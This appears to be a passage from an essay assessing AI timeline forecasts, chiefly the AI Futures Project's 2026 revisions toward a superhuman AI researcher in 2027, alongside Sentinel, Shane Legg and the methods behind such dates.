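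Todd's results are better evidence about forecasting than the failed predictions of Good and Moravec, because the questions were precise and many have been settled. But the forecasts he scored were about tests and revenue, over a period when AI progress was unusually fast. Computers can check answers to FrontierMath problems, which makes the test easier to train for than most human work. People who underestimated progress on such tests could still be right that a machine with the full range of human abilities is a long way off.

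The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has been more open than most to having its forecasts checked. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other changes such as slower growth in computation. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but its error was much smaller than that of most other forecasts, which were too slow.

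### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, its head, had expected AI good enough to replace a company's programmers in late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even under the project's most aggressive model.

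All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For office work, that second milestone is close to human-level AI, and beyond it in quality.

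They reached these dates in several ways:

| What the forecast extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on an index of AI ability | July to December 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much more work they get done with AI | Mid-2028 |
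| The project's full model, limited to cases that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic and so share any errors in those. The trends also cover a short period. The last row comes from a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong. Keeping only the cases in which the model happened to be right doesn't show that it will be right about the following year, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not determine why it had been wrong. Still, they published the failure and revised their view quickly, as good forecasters should.

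The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to the news site Nextgov/FCW. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, connects the new forecasts with AI's effect on the speed of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects more revisions that followed METR's report, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain. Since these people were largely reacting to one report about one company, their forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

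Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, gave his latest forecast on November 25. The news site Digg reported that he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is a lower bar than beating experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg helped write, uses a higher bar than his. It finds AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks "plausible" by 2030.

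Legg has favored a date near 2028 for human-level AI for well over a decade. He told Patel in 2023 that he had formed this view after reading Kurzweil, and that he expected growth in computing power and data to make powerful learning methods possible. If he is right, he will be the best example of a forecaster who reached the right date from a hardware trend. One success would not prove the method sound, since many people have used similar trends to reach different dates, but it would be some evidence that such trends help predict the date.

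Brain mapping plays no visible part in any of these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model still needs an estimate of the effective compute required to automate programming, the kind of figure Cotra took from the brain. The project first based this estimate on the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses," because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

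They track how far the speed-up exceeds 1 and estimate how often that excess doubles. In an invented example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess doubles every year, the speed-up would be 2 after one year and 3 after two. A forecaster still has to decide how large a speed-up counts as full automation, so the forecast still needs a linking premise. But programming and research are much closer to the abilities in question than the number of synapses in a brain or the cost of tracing a neuron.

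These forecasts will also be easier to check than the older ones, such as Moravec's, which took 22 years to test. The AI Futures Project's central expectation will have been wrong if no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development.
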